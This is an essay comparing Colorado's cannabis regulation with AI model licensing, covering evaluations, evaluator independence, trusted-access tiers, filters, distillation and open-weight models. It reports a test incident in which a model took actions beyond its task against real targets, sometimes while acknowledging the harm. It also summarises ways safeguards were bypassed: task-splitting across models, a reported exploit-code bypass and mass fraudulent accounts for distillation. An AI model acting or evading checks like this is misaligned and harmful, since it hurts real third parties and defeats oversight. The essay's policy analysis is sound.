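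In July 2026, Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and safeguards off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked, it said that an attack would harm real people.

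UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If British law had required those tests before a release, the government would have had to delay every new model during the pause or allow some to be released without them.

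### The user's share of the danger

The same amount of THC can affect a person differently depending on whether they eat it or smoke it. The danger of an AI model depends even more on how people use it and what they combine it with.

Trajectory Labs, a firm hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions it got one by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects, perhaps rightly, that weaker models could have done about as well unaided. Even so, a certificate for one model can't cover every combination of models a customer might use.

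Results also depend on the user's skill. In Anthropic's biology exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, and people who didn't carried them forward. In another exercise, teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of the two teams that included plant disease specialists from those of the three teams with general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model.

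Novices get less out of the same models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory, participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People will probably get better at using these tools, and a model could then become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

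### No agreed unit

Cannabis laboratories all measure the same THC molecule, so two competent ones should get nearly the same figure from the same oil. A model's capability is measured in the units of whichever test the evaluator picked, and even a small change to that test can change the result.

When Anthropic updated the software that runs its virology question test, the score of one model, Opus 5, fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and that of another, Mythos 5, rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but Opus 5 would have exceeded a legal limit of 0.57 only under the old software, and Mythos 5 only under the new.

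A model's score can also vary when the same test is repeated. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers, found large differences between runs. Testers can repeat each task many times and report the spread, much as a laboratory would test several buds from one plant.

A bigger problem is that models outgrow the tests. Anthropic gives its models known crashes in an old version of Firefox, without some of its outer defences, and asks them to build exploits. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245 (98%), so the test can barely measure further improvement. Similarly, METR (2026) found in June that 38 of its hardest software tasks were not hard enough to put an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do.

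Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research skill because recent models have beaten the best human scores. A cannabis laboratory, by contrast, can keep using the same potency test when growers breed stronger plants.

Capability can also rise after a sale. In the RNA design test, Anthropic normally gives the model about two hours. When it instead gave the model a full day and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Any customer could do something similar by saving what worked and giving the model more time. Better tools, retraining and cooperation with other models add further gains, which testers can only guess at before release and a compute threshold does not account for.

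### Where models are easier to test than cannabis

Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so one good test covers them all, whereas a cannabis laboratory has to judge a whole harvest from a few grams. A developer also can't skew the result by submitting the best-looking part, as a grower could. The tester only needs to be sure of examining the right file. A short digital fingerprint calculated from the weights would show whether the model on sale was the one that passed. This is an inference from how files work, and a regulator would need access to the developer's servers to check the fingerprint.

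Products that share the same weights can differ in what they let users do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but when Fable's filters flag a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model usually answers it. A licensing agency would need test results for both, because testing Fable shows what an ordinary customer can do, while testing Mythos shows what someone who stole the weights or got around the filters might do.

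A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can also retest a model whenever someone discovers a new method of attack. If the result is bad, the developer can cut off every customer the same day, whereas Colorado's Marijuana Enforcement Division takes months on average to issue even a warning.

Neither advantage lasts once a developer publishes the weights, because people can then alter their own copies. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A regulator that finds a dangerous skill in a hosted model may therefore have only about half a year before a similar skill appears in a model that nobody can withdraw.

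### Who lets the testers in, and who pays them

Some AI developers hire their testers, as Colorado's cannabis producers do. Anthropic, for example, hired the testers who attacked Fable 5.1. Other evaluators depend on developers for access instead of money.

METR was not paid for its tests of recent Anthropic models. For Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access through Anthropic's servers, scores from 212 tests, written answers to its questions and an interview with one employee (METR 2026). METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose, but the developer could still decline to invite it back.

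The terms were tighter when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They expected different terms in future, after a new announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators.

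Giving evaluators more access has not always made more evidence public. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and saw far more internal information than in its earlier tests. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from what METR could publish, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of its findings depended on the removed material.

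That evidence bears on an ongoing dispute over whether Anthropic's models have crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, partly on the grounds that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate of the speedup at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. He objected when Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold too. Outsiders can't settle the argument without the missing pages, which Anthropic removed. Anthropic also wrote the threshold and decided whether its model had crossed it.

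A state-backed institute such as UK AISI avoids one of these pressures because it does not need a developer's fee. Private funders can also limit their influence to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio supported Hong and colleagues' trial. Each had one seat on the advisory board and was consulted on the design, but neither had authority over it.

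The audits that American states and the White House want are likely to look more like Colorado's arrangement, in which the developer hires the auditor. A licensing agency could instead assign the evaluator, collect the fee from the developer and make access a condition of the licence. Trade secrets would be the hardest part. The agency could read the evidence that Anthropic removed and keep it confidential, but the public would then have to trust the agency's interpretation.

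## What can a seller check about the buyer?

Testing a model before release doesn't show who will use it or for what. Cannabis shops face a simpler version of that problem, because they may sell recreational cannabis only to people aged 21 or over. Their age checks work well and are the clearest success in Colorado's record.

### The undercover age check

Colorado's Marijuana Enforcement Division tests shops by sending in operatives aged between 18 and 20 and a half to try to buy cannabis. According to its *Newsroom*, it made 469 of these checks in 2025, with a compliance rate of 99%. The Marijuana Herald counted two failures. If the Division had picked the shops at random, that result would put the true failure rate between about 0.05% and 1.5%.

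Inspectors do not choose shops at random, though. Colorado had 687 shops in 2025, so at least 218 of them had no undercover check that year. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor examined July 2018 to June 2022, when the Division's analysts drew up a monthly list of shops that had failed a check, were overdue for one or had never had one. Inspectors did not go on to check 75 of the 629 listed shops. The pandemic may explain 19 of these, but the auditors found no clear reason for the other 56. In the same period, inspectors checked 36 shops five times each, although none of them had ever failed.

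Follow-up after a failure was worse. A shop that sells to an operative is supposed to stay on the list until it has passed two more checks. Of 67 shops that had failed, 16 had no further check and 28 had only one. Inspectors said they had to schedule checks around where their operatives lived and when they were free. The 2025 pass rate is therefore good evidence about the shops inspectors visited but weaker evidence about the rest.

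The age check works partly because the clerk only has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the state has already put the answer on the customer's driving licence. The clerk doesn't have to judge the customer's character or plans. An inspector can also repeat the test at any shop, and the result leaves little room for dispute because the shop either sold the cannabis or refused.

The check covers only what happens at the counter, so it can't stop an adult from buying cannabis for a teenager. An operative who shows a genuine card tests whether the clerk reads it, but not whether the clerk would notice a good forgery. In its reply to the auditors, the Division also raised the difficulty of home delivery, where the driver hands over the product at a private house.

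### Why the ounce limit was harder to enforce

A clerk can weigh out the legal limit of one ounce, but can't tell from a customer's ID whether they bought another ounce an hour ago. Some customers exploited this by "looping", which Foody, of the Associated Press, describes as buying the maximum and returning to the same retailer for more on the same day.

The best-known case involved Sweet Leaf, a chain of Denver dispensaries. Prosecutors believed that loopers had bought more than two tons of cannabis there to sell illegally, which would take more than 64,000 purchases at an ounce a visit. Denver police raided most of the chain's shops in December 2017 after a year-long investigation and arrested at least 18 clerks. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges against all the clerks. According to Westword, the company's lawyers argued that the one-ounce limit applied to each transaction, not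 to a day's purchases. The Division maintained that looping was already illegal.

The owners did not test that argument at trial. On 25 January 2019 all three pleaded guilty to illegally distributing marijuana and violating the state's organised crime law, and each received a year in prison. Two parent companies agreed to pay fines of $125,000 each. Two former store managers had already received 30 days in jail, and a grand jury indicted ten other people for looping. The Denver District Attorney's Office's *Sweet Leaf Owners Plead Guilty to Illegal Marijuana Distribution* (2019) reports these details and says the case began when a member of the public noticed the same people making several purchases at one shop in a day and told the police.

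METRC was poorly suited to finding the scheme. Its record of a package ends at the sale and does not identify a recreational buyer, so a shop could correctly record every ounce sold through looping and its inventory would still balance. This gap is partly deliberate, because Amendment 64 protects privacy by barring the state from requiring recreational shops to collect personal information beyond the identification that proves a customer's age.

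Colorado can track medical patients' purchases across shops because it already keeps a register of patients. House Bill 21-1317, a 2021 law, requires medical shops to record each sale immediately against the patient's registry number, which lets the next shop see whether the patient has reached the daily limit. This makes it much harder for patients to exceed the limit by going from shop to shop, as recreational customers still can, but it also creates a record of how much cannabis each patient buys.

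### Sorting customers by trust

An ordinary customer of an AI provider may supply little more than an email address and a payment method. Leading developers have begun to ask for much more from customers who want access to the abilities the developers consider most dangerous.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic considered the model so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The programme began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic later announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

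On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5. Its filters pass flagged requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and model distillation to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the same model with some filters lifted, remained available only to approved users. By September Anthropic had set up two programmes through which professionals could get fewer restrictions, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

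Colorado also started with a group it knew, its medical cannabis companies. The Division wanted sellers it could manage, whereas Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had the same tool. The defenders' head start lasts only until a comparable open-weight model appears, because no seller checks who uses an open-weight model.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has formal tiers. The table is based on the company's help pages, as they stood in late 2026.

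| Tier | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Models with their normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, requires another approval on top of Red. Individual applicants must be at least 18 and go through government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device holding a code that nobody can copy. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to get one. The key makes it much harder to sell access to a trusted account to dozens of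 strangers at once by sharing a password, though the owner could still hand over the device.

These checks establish who the customer is and what work they say they do, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular computer. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems they own or have explicit authority to test, but the person who can confirm that authority is the system's owner, who may not be an OpenAI customer. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

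A provider could make permission easier to check, more like a buyer's age. Website owners already prove that they control an address by publishing a code on it, and a provider could ask for the same proof before its model attacks that address. This suggestion is an inference from how web services work, and it would not help with software that a customer analyses on their own machine.

### When the government asked for nationality

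On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

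Cannabis shops avoid this problem because clerks ask for proof of age before every sale. An AI provider that has never checked its customers' passports cannot quickly check millions of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, says that developers and their customers now need to consider controls for establishing users' nationality. A law that limits model access by nationality or profession should therefore give providers time to collect proof before it takes effect, or it will shut out the people it was meant to allow.

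### What the seller can see

A shop learns nothing about what happens to the cannabis after the customer leaves, but an AI provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can, in principle, read every request and answer. The table's comparison of the two is inferred from the rules and programmes above.

| Fact about the buyer | Cannabis shop | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Age or identity | Proved by an official card | Proved by an official card, if the provider asks |
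| Quantity | One sale; purchases elsewhere are hidden | All use of one account; other accounts may be hidden |
| Use | Unknown | Visible, request by request |
| Purpose | Unknown | Guessed from the requests |

The last row is the hardest to check because the same request can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ that causes the disease. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A person planning an attack can describe the work as ordinary research, and the provider has only that description to judge by.

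Anthropic responds by setting its filters to also stop many requests that are probably harmless. It said in June that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Suppose the true figure was 5%, one session in 1,000 was malicious, and the filters caught every malicious one. Out of 1,000 sessions, the filters would redirect 50, and 49 of those would be harmless. The malicious share is invented, but the result would be similar for any small share. An age check rarely makes this kind of error, because an adult with a valid card gets served.

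A bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June shows the pressure to make filters stricter. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, so the bypass gave the researchers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding work more often.

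Blocking 99% of attempts works much better in a shop than on a server, because a computer program can make many more attempts in the same time. If each undercover visit in 2025 had an independent 0.43% chance of ending in a sale, a teenager who tried 20 shops would have had about an 8% chance of success. If a filter let through the same 0.43% of attempts, a program that made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9957^1,000).

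In practice the attempts are not independent, and a provider can close an account after the first few suspicious ones. The provider has an advantage over a shop here because it has a written record of every failed attempt. Closing the account helps much less if the customer has another one ready.

### One buyer with thousands of accounts

Companies that sell model access want to stop competitors from collecting answers to train their own models (distillation). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese developers had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Individual requests could look harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which was suspicious only because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

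By September the reported numbers were much larger. Anthropic said it had found five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). It attributed 151 million of these, made between May and July, to the Chinese company Alibaba. That campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

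Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has reasons to emphasise the problem, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind its counts. But OpenAI has made accusations too. It told a committee of the House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' answers, according to Just Security. In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which described buyers who spread their requests across cloud services and resellers so that no single seller would notice.

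The trick resembles looping but is harder for the seller to detect. At Sweet Leaf, a bystander noticed the same people coming back, whereas a model provider sees thousands of different names and has to work out that they belong together. Anthropic linked accounts using internet addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, and in one campaign it matched details to the public profiles of a company's senior staff. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid model distillation among ordinary customers' requests.

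A purchase limit of 500 exchanges a day would probably have slowed the later campaign, attributed to Alibaba, but had little effect on the earlier ones. The accounts attributed to Alibaba averaged up to 860 exchanges each on the peak day. The 24,000 accounts in the February report averaged about 670 each over the whole period, which a busy programmer could match. No limit could stop small-scale copying, since 1,000 examples can be enough and one customer could collect those without attracting attention.

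Colorado's 2021 law gives shops a shared record to deal with patients who visit several of them. The nearest AI equivalent is the technical information about suspicious accounts that Anthropic says it shares with other developers and cloud companies. A full equivalent, in which every provider checked each customer against a common register, would help with attackers who split a harmful task between two companies' models. But it would need a reliable way to identify every customer, and it could reveal which AI services each person used.

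Some defences don't depend on who the buyer is. Since September, new accounts that connect their own software to Claude can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This closed a known way of extracting that reasoning, and Anthropic does not have to decide which customers are honest.

### The cost to honest customers

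To detect more misuse, a provider has to collect more information about its legitimate customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on its strongest models, including that of business customers, be stored for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. It said that it would not train models on this data, would log every time an employee viewed it, and would delete nearly all of it after 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned clients that safety monitoring and possible government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". Even with Anthropic's promises, a bank or hospital may reasonably refuse to have its confidential work stored.

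In September Anthropic offered large customers a compromise in which they would store the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until this was ready, eligible customers could use the models with no data stored. The compromise should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account. If the customer itself is the culprit, it has the same weakness as METRC's self-reported entries, because the customer would usually be checking itself.

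Restrictions also exclude people with good reasons to use the models. At launch, Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. An August update cut these diversions by about 85%, which mostly helped patients, students and doctors, but left professional research in virology, toxicology and drug design blocked. Anthropic's new programme for life scientists is meant to fill that gap. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of American organisations could use it, so a foreign hospital's security team could not get access even if it passed every other check.

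OpenAI's Daybreak is not available in every region. When an applicant fails verification, the company's support staff can't overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also apologised for a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Colorado must give a reason when it refuses a cannabis licence, and a regulator could require AI providers to do the same when they refuse trusted access. The reasons would need to be general enough not to help impostors pass the checks, but a reason such as "your documents did not match" would still give an honest applicant something to correct.

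### Could a regulator send in undercover customers?

Colorado's age check is easy to copy because the inspector behaves like any other customer. An AI regulator could hire testers to apply for trusted access with invented employers, open 50 accounts for one person, or ask a public model for help that its provider has promised to refuse. The regulator could then publish the share of attempts that each provider stopped. Providers would not have to hand over their weights or trade secrets. This proposal is an inference from the Division's practice.

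Undercover tests would work best on identity checks, where the right response to a false application is clear. Tests of the filters would be harder to score, because the regulator would first have to decide which answers are dangerous. Developers already pay outsiders to attack their filters. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public bounty in which more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal bypass, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. UK AISI nevertheless made progress towards one in a short testing period. A regulator's undercover tests would add regular checks after release, provided that the regulator was more reliable than the Division in retesting companies that had failed.

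## Did the licensed market replace the unlicensed one?

Age checks and laboratory tests protect only people who buy from licensed shops, so the value of Colorado's system depends largely on how many cannabis users switched to them. Licensed shops now probably supply most of what Coloradans consume. Illegal growing for sale in other states may have increased after legalisation, but the evidence for this is weaker.

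### How much of the demand is legal?

The Division commissioned consultants to compare the cannabis that shops sold with the amount people used. METRC gives the first figure. To estimate the second, Orens, Light and colleagues (2018), in *Market Size and Demand for Marijuana in Colorado*, divided users into groups, from occasional to daily, and added up the result for each:

consumption = number of users × days of use a year × grams per day of use

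In 2014 the consultants expected licensed sellers to supply about 65% of consumption. For 2017 they estimated that residents and visitors used 208.6 tonnes, while shops sold 301.7 tonnes, counting edibles and concentrates as the weight of flower needed to make them. They concluded that the licensed market had fully absorbed the old illicit market for residents and visitors.

That does not follow from the two totals, because people did not consume everything they bought in Colorado. The share that matters is:

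legal share = (licensed sales − licensed cannabis stored or taken elsewhere) ÷ consumption in Colorado

If customers stored or took out of the state a total of 93 tonnes, legal sales supplied the whole local market. If the total was 150 tonnes, legal sales supplied 73% and unlicensed dealers supplied the other 27%. Orens and colleagues point to purchases carried across state lines. None of Colorado's neighbours had a recreational market in 2017, and sales per person were high in several border regions.

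The consumption figure is also uncertain. About 222,000 people who used cannabis almost every day accounted for 71% of residents' consumption. If they used 69% more than the consultants assumed, the 93-tonne gap would disappear. The estimate for residents rose by 41% between 2015 and 2016, faster than habits usually change. According to North Forty News' *Marijuana Enforcement Division's 2019 Regulated Marijuana Market Update Indicates Market Maturity*, federal surveys missed products other than flower, so the method underestimated consumption and made the legal share look too high.

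By 2019 the gap between licensed sales and estimated consumption had widened. The Colorado Marijuana Enforcement Division's *2019 Regulated Marijuana Market Update* gives sales of 357.5 tonnes and estimated consumption of 223.5 tonnes. New Frontier Data, which sells data to the industry, estimates in *Legal Cannabis at Five* that the legal market served over 80% of demand after its first five years. That seems more believable than 100%, though neither estimate counts cannabis grown illegally in Colorado for sale elsewhere.

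In late 2025 Governor Jared Polis wrote that the state's industry "drives out criminals and cartels", according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado marijuana sales hit $1B in 2025*. Local dealers probably lost most of their customers, but growers supplying other states could have prospered at the same time.

Licensed shops also served new demand. The number of adults who reported using cannabis in the past month rose by about 56% between the 2011–12 and 2015–16 federal surveys. Some of that increase may have come from existing users becoming more willing to report it.

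### Teenagers

Opponents of legalisation feared that teenagers would use more cannabis. The state's Healthy Kids Colorado Survey and the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey both ask high school students whether they used it in the past 30 days.

| Year | Colorado | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| 2019 | 20.6% | 21.7% |
| 2021 | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 2023 | 12.8% | 17.0% |

Colorado's rate of teenage cannabis use fell by 6.9 percentage points between 2013 and 2023, and the national rate fell by 6.4. The difference is too small to mean much in surveys of this kind. Most of Colorado's fall came between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic kept teenagers at home and away from friends who might have shared cannabis with them. The national rate fell at the same time, so Colorado's shops are unlikely to have caused the drop.

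Comparing teenage use in Colorado with the national figure is imperfect, because the national figure includes many other states that legalised cannabis during the decade. Still, a large increase caused by legalisation should have shown up by now, and it has not. The surveys are weaker evidence that licensing reduced teenage use. They also don't record whether a teenager's cannabis came from a dealer or from an adult who bought it in a shop.

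### Cannabis that left the state

Police seizures are the most direct evidence of out-of-state sales. Rocky Mountain HIDTA, a federally funded partnership of police agencies that was critical of legalisation, counted an average of 242 highway seizures of Colorado cannabis a year in 2009–2012 and 346 a year in 2013–2016, an increase of 43%. But the number of seizures also depends on how hard police look, and officers in Kansas and Nebraska had good reason to look harder at cars from Colorado after 2014. Seizures also seldom show whether the cannabis came from a shop, a licensed farm or a home grow.

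The economists Zhuang Hao and Benjamin Cowan dealt with some of these problems by comparing counties within neighbouring states, setting those on the border of a state that had legalised cannabis against those farther away. Possession arrests rose in the border counties relative to the others, but arrests for selling or growing did not clearly rise. That pattern fits residents driving across the border to buy for themselves better than it fits large-scale smuggling.

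Prosecutions show that large-scale smuggling happened too. In June 2017 Colorado's attorney general announced indictments against 62 people and 12 businesses accused of growing cannabis in warehouses and homes and sending more than 100 pounds a month to other states. In May 2019 federal and local officers searched about 250 homes and businesses in the Denver area and seized more than 80,000 plants. Licensed growers were growing about 1.1 million plants on an average day that year, so this one operation found the equivalent of 7% of the legal crop, though nobody knows how much of the illegal crop it missed.

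METRC can show only how much cannabis the licensed companies lost track of. The Colorado Marijuana Enforcement Division's *2020 Regulated Marijuana Market Update* could not account for 29.3 tonnes, or 4.4% of the year's supply. Most of it could be drying loss, typing errors and waste. The estimate also depends on the method: for 2017, the consultants first found 6.4 unexplained tonnes, then 20.2 after changing their calculation.

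### Plants at home

Amendment 64 let each adult grow six plants, and medical rules let some patients and caregivers grow as many as 99. Police complained that illegal growers rented suburban houses and used these allowances as cover. An officer who found 60 plants had to work out whether several people's allowances covered the crop or the grower was selling it.

In 2017 the legislature limited most homes to 12 plants from January 2018, however many adults lived there. Towns and counties could allow more, and registered patients could have up to 24 where local rules permitted. If each plant yields half a pound and a grower harvests four times a year, a house with 99 plants would produce 198 pounds a year, and one with 12 would produce 24. Police no longer had to prove that a grower with 60 plants intended to sell them, because growing that many was itself an offence in most places. A companion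 law gave police nearly $6 million a year in cannabis tax money for cases against illegal growers.

The limit's effect on illegal growing is hard to judge. No agency counts home plants, and the 2019 raids came more than a year after the limit took effect. More raids could mean that illegal growing had increased or that the new law and funding were working.

### What falling prices do to honest companies

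Licensed sales rose from $684 million in 2014 to $2.19 billion in 2020, then fell 40% to $1.32 billion in 2025, according to the Department of Revenue figures in The Marijuana Herald's *Colorado Marijuana Taxes Reach $19.3 Million in January* (2026). Axios' *Marijuana prices in Colorado hit record low* (2026) puts the drop from 2024 to 2025 at 6.4%. The Division's own report gives 19%, as The Marijuana Herald noted, possibly because it compared part of 2025 with all of 2024. Sales continued to decline in 2026. Greenway's *Colorado marijuana sales continue downward trend in 2026* (2026) found the lowest daily average for January and February since the start of the decade.

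Lower prices account for most of the early decline in sales. *Colorado's mellowing marijuana industry* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024) reports that the price of a gram of recreational flower fell 29%, from $4.83 in 2021 to $3.43 in 2023. Sales fell by about the same proportion, so customers were probably buying similar amounts for less money.

The 2025 decline looks different because customers bought less. MJBizDaily's *Colorado cannabis sales drop in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of items sold fell by 7.3%, slightly more than revenue. The Division blames legalisation in other states and competition from intoxicating hemp products. If it is right about other states, some of Colorado's earlier sales must have depended on out-of-state buyers, which is another reason to doubt that the surplus in the 2017 estimate stayed in Colorado.

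Overproduction also pushed prices down. Licensed companies' stocks rose from 53 tonnes at the end of 2015 to 214 tonnes at the end of 2020, about half a year's sales. Colorado's limits on plant numbers did little to prevent overproduction, since at the end of 2017 recreational growers were growing only 34% of the plants they were allowed.

A low price hurts honest companies more than cheats. The table uses the state's average wholesale price for flower in autumn 2021 and spring 2026, excludes tax, and assumes invented costs of $450 a pound for growing and $120 a pound for tags, tests, security and record-keeping.

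| Profit per pound | At $1,316 (2021) | At $607 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Company that follows the rules | $746 | $37 |
| Company that skips the $120 | $866 | $157 |

In 2021 the cheating company earned 16% more than the honest one. In 2026 it earned more than four times as much, and a small rise in costs would have put the honest company out of business. The average 2025 penalty of about $1,300 would cancel the savings from cheating on only 11 pounds. Manufacturers that use cheap hemp oil also have a cost advantage, according to MJBizDaily's *Colorado cannabis regulators promise crackdown on hemp THC inversion* (2026).

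The number of recreational growing licences fell by 48% between 2021 and 2025. These figures do not show whether the companies that closed were more honest than the ones that survived, but they suggest that the Division should inspect more when prices collapse.

### When should the state crack down?

Pérez-Dávila and colleagues, writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argue that until licensed shops can meet demand, closing unlicensed ones mostly drives customers to better-hidden dealers. They say that once legal supply is stable and easy to reach, the state should act against the remaining illegal sellers, mainly with administrative penalties instead of prison. The exception is synthetic cannabinoids, which they want the state to pursue from the start because the health risks are more severe and less predictable.

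Colorado roughly followed this order. It opened shops in 2014, let supply grow, and tightened the rules on home growing three years later. But illegal growers had those three years to rent houses, find buyers in other states and learn to avoid the police.

Bob Troyer, then the US attorney for Colorado, argued the opposite in The Denver Post in 2018. He wrote that the black market had "exploded" after commercial sales began, and that international trafficking groups had moved in to use the state as a base. If he was right, a bigger legal supply would not shrink the part of the illegal market that worried him, because its customers lived in places with no legal shops.

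New York has tested early enforcement more directly. It closed hundreds of unlicensed shops in 2024, when it still had few licensed ones, and legal sales grew quickly afterwards. The number of licensed shops also grew, so the closures may not explain all of that growth in sales. Pérez-Dávila and colleagues also conclude from New York that a well-designed system can still start badly without enough enforcement staff, which fits poorly with their advice to wait.

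The Niskanen advice seems right for local customers, who will usually choose a nearby legal shop if the price is reasonable. Troyer's objection is stronger for exports, because Colorado could not reduce them by opening more shops. Pérez-Dávila and colleagues concede that after more than a decade, legalisation has had "mediocre to poor" results on most measures of public health and compliance.

### Where would unlicensed AI come from?

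If the United States licensed frontier AI developers, people who did not want to deal with a licensed developer could instead use open-weight models, foreign developers' models or stolen weights.

Open-weight models are the easiest to get. The best ones UK AISI tested were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported that on 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model it promoted as an American alternative to Chinese ones. The newsletter also reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. An American licensing law could require Amazon to get approval before releasing a model like Ergo, but it would not bind Kimi's developer.

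A slow licensing process could make unlicensed models more attractive. If unlicensed models trail by four to seven months, a three-month review would cut the licensed models' lead to one to four months, and an eight-month review would put them behind. The effect would be smaller if open-weight developers depend on distillation, because they could not train on the answers of a model still waiting for approval.

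Stolen weights are a smaller source of supply but could be the most dangerous, since a thief might get a model that its developer had judged too risky to release. Suppose six developers each have a 2% chance per year of having a model's weights stolen, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45%. Colorado could tolerate losing track of 4.4% of its cannabis because the missing cannabis was a small part of the supply, but a single stolen copy of a model's weights contains all of the model's capabilities.

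### Crops and copies

Enforcement can raise the price of illegal cannabis because dealers must replace what police seize. If growing a pound costs $300 and police seize a fifth of all shipments, a dealer has to grow 1.25 pounds to sell one, at a cost of $375. The dealer will also want payment for the risk of prison. Licensed shops can then compete even though they pay tax.

Seizing copies of a released AI model does not lastingly reduce the supply. If police deleted 999 of every 1,000 copies, anyone with a remaining copy could replace the deleted ones for almost nothing.

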